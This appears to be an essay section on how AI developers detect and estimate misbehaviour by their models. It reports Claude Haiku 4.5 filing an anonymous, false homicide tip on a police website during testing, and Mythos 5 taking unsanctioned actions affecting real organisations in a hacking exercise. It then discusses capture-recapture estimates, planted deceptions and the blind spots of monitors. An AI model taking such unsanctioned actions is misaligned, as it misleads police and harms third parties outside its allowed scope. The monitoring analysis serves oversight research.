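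The form was a tip about a homicide, which Claude Haiku 4.5 sent to the Philadelphia police in July. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that the model left the name and contact fields blank and wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description. Fortune reported in October that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

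Nothing in these accounts suggests that Haiku 4.5 tried to hide what it had done. Anthropic had full control of the model and still took two months to notice, so the delay reflects how closely people were looking. A model that hid its actions could presumably have gone unnoticed for longer. Anthropic has since restricted some kinds of internet access during testing, which prevents such actions whether or not anyone is monitoring the model.

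### What the caught cases reveal about the rest

A confirmed case proves that a behaviour exists and sets a minimum for how often it happens. Estimating how many cases go undetected is much harder, as Anthropic found when it searched for hacking incidents.

Anthropic began with about 141,000 transcripts of hacking exercises in which it thought models could have reached the internet, and found three incidents. It had overlooked another set, which was discovered in August while staff were gathering material for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. These transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe.

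The four incidents involved seven runs, or about one serious run for every 1.3 million transcripts that the initial scan flagged. People could never have read that many transcripts, so the overseer's ability to record everything a model does was valuable here only because another AI system could read them.

Finding all four incidents again is limited evidence that the search is thorough. A search that catches only 47% of such incidents would still find all four about 5% of the time, and Anthropic already knew about these four when it designed the search. The result is fairly good evidence that few similar incidents remain, but it is little evidence about incidents that a model tried to hide, because the models in these four made no attempt to conceal what they did.

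Comparing two independent searches can give a better estimate of how many deceptions were missed. Suppose one method finds 20 deceptions, another finds 15, and 10 appear on both lists. The second method found half of what the first one found, so it probably catches about half of all the deceptions, which suggests a total of 30. Together the methods have found 25, so about five are still undetected. Ecologists estimate fish populations in much the same way, by marking some fish, releasing them and counting how many marked fish turn up in the next catch.

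The estimate will be too low if the two methods miss the same cases. Two monitors that both read a model's reasoning would agree closely on deceptions that show up there, and both would miss the rest. A reasoning monitor and a probe make a better pair, though a lie could still escape both.

A behaviour can be common in one situation and still be absent from thousands of tests of other situations. Anthropic's audits before release gave no warning of misbehaviour as severe as the hacking incidents, because they never included a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. Yet in a separate hacking exercise that UK AISI ran with internet access, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

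Overseers can also measure their own performance by planting deceptions, as DARPA planted flaws in software for its competition. If a company secretly adds 100 deceptive transcripts to the ones its monitors read, and they catch 80, it can directly estimate the catch rate at 80%. It can also see whether tired reviewers have begun to dismiss real alarms. But people have to write the planted deceptions or get a model to produce them, so the estimate covers only the kinds of deception that somebody has already thought of.
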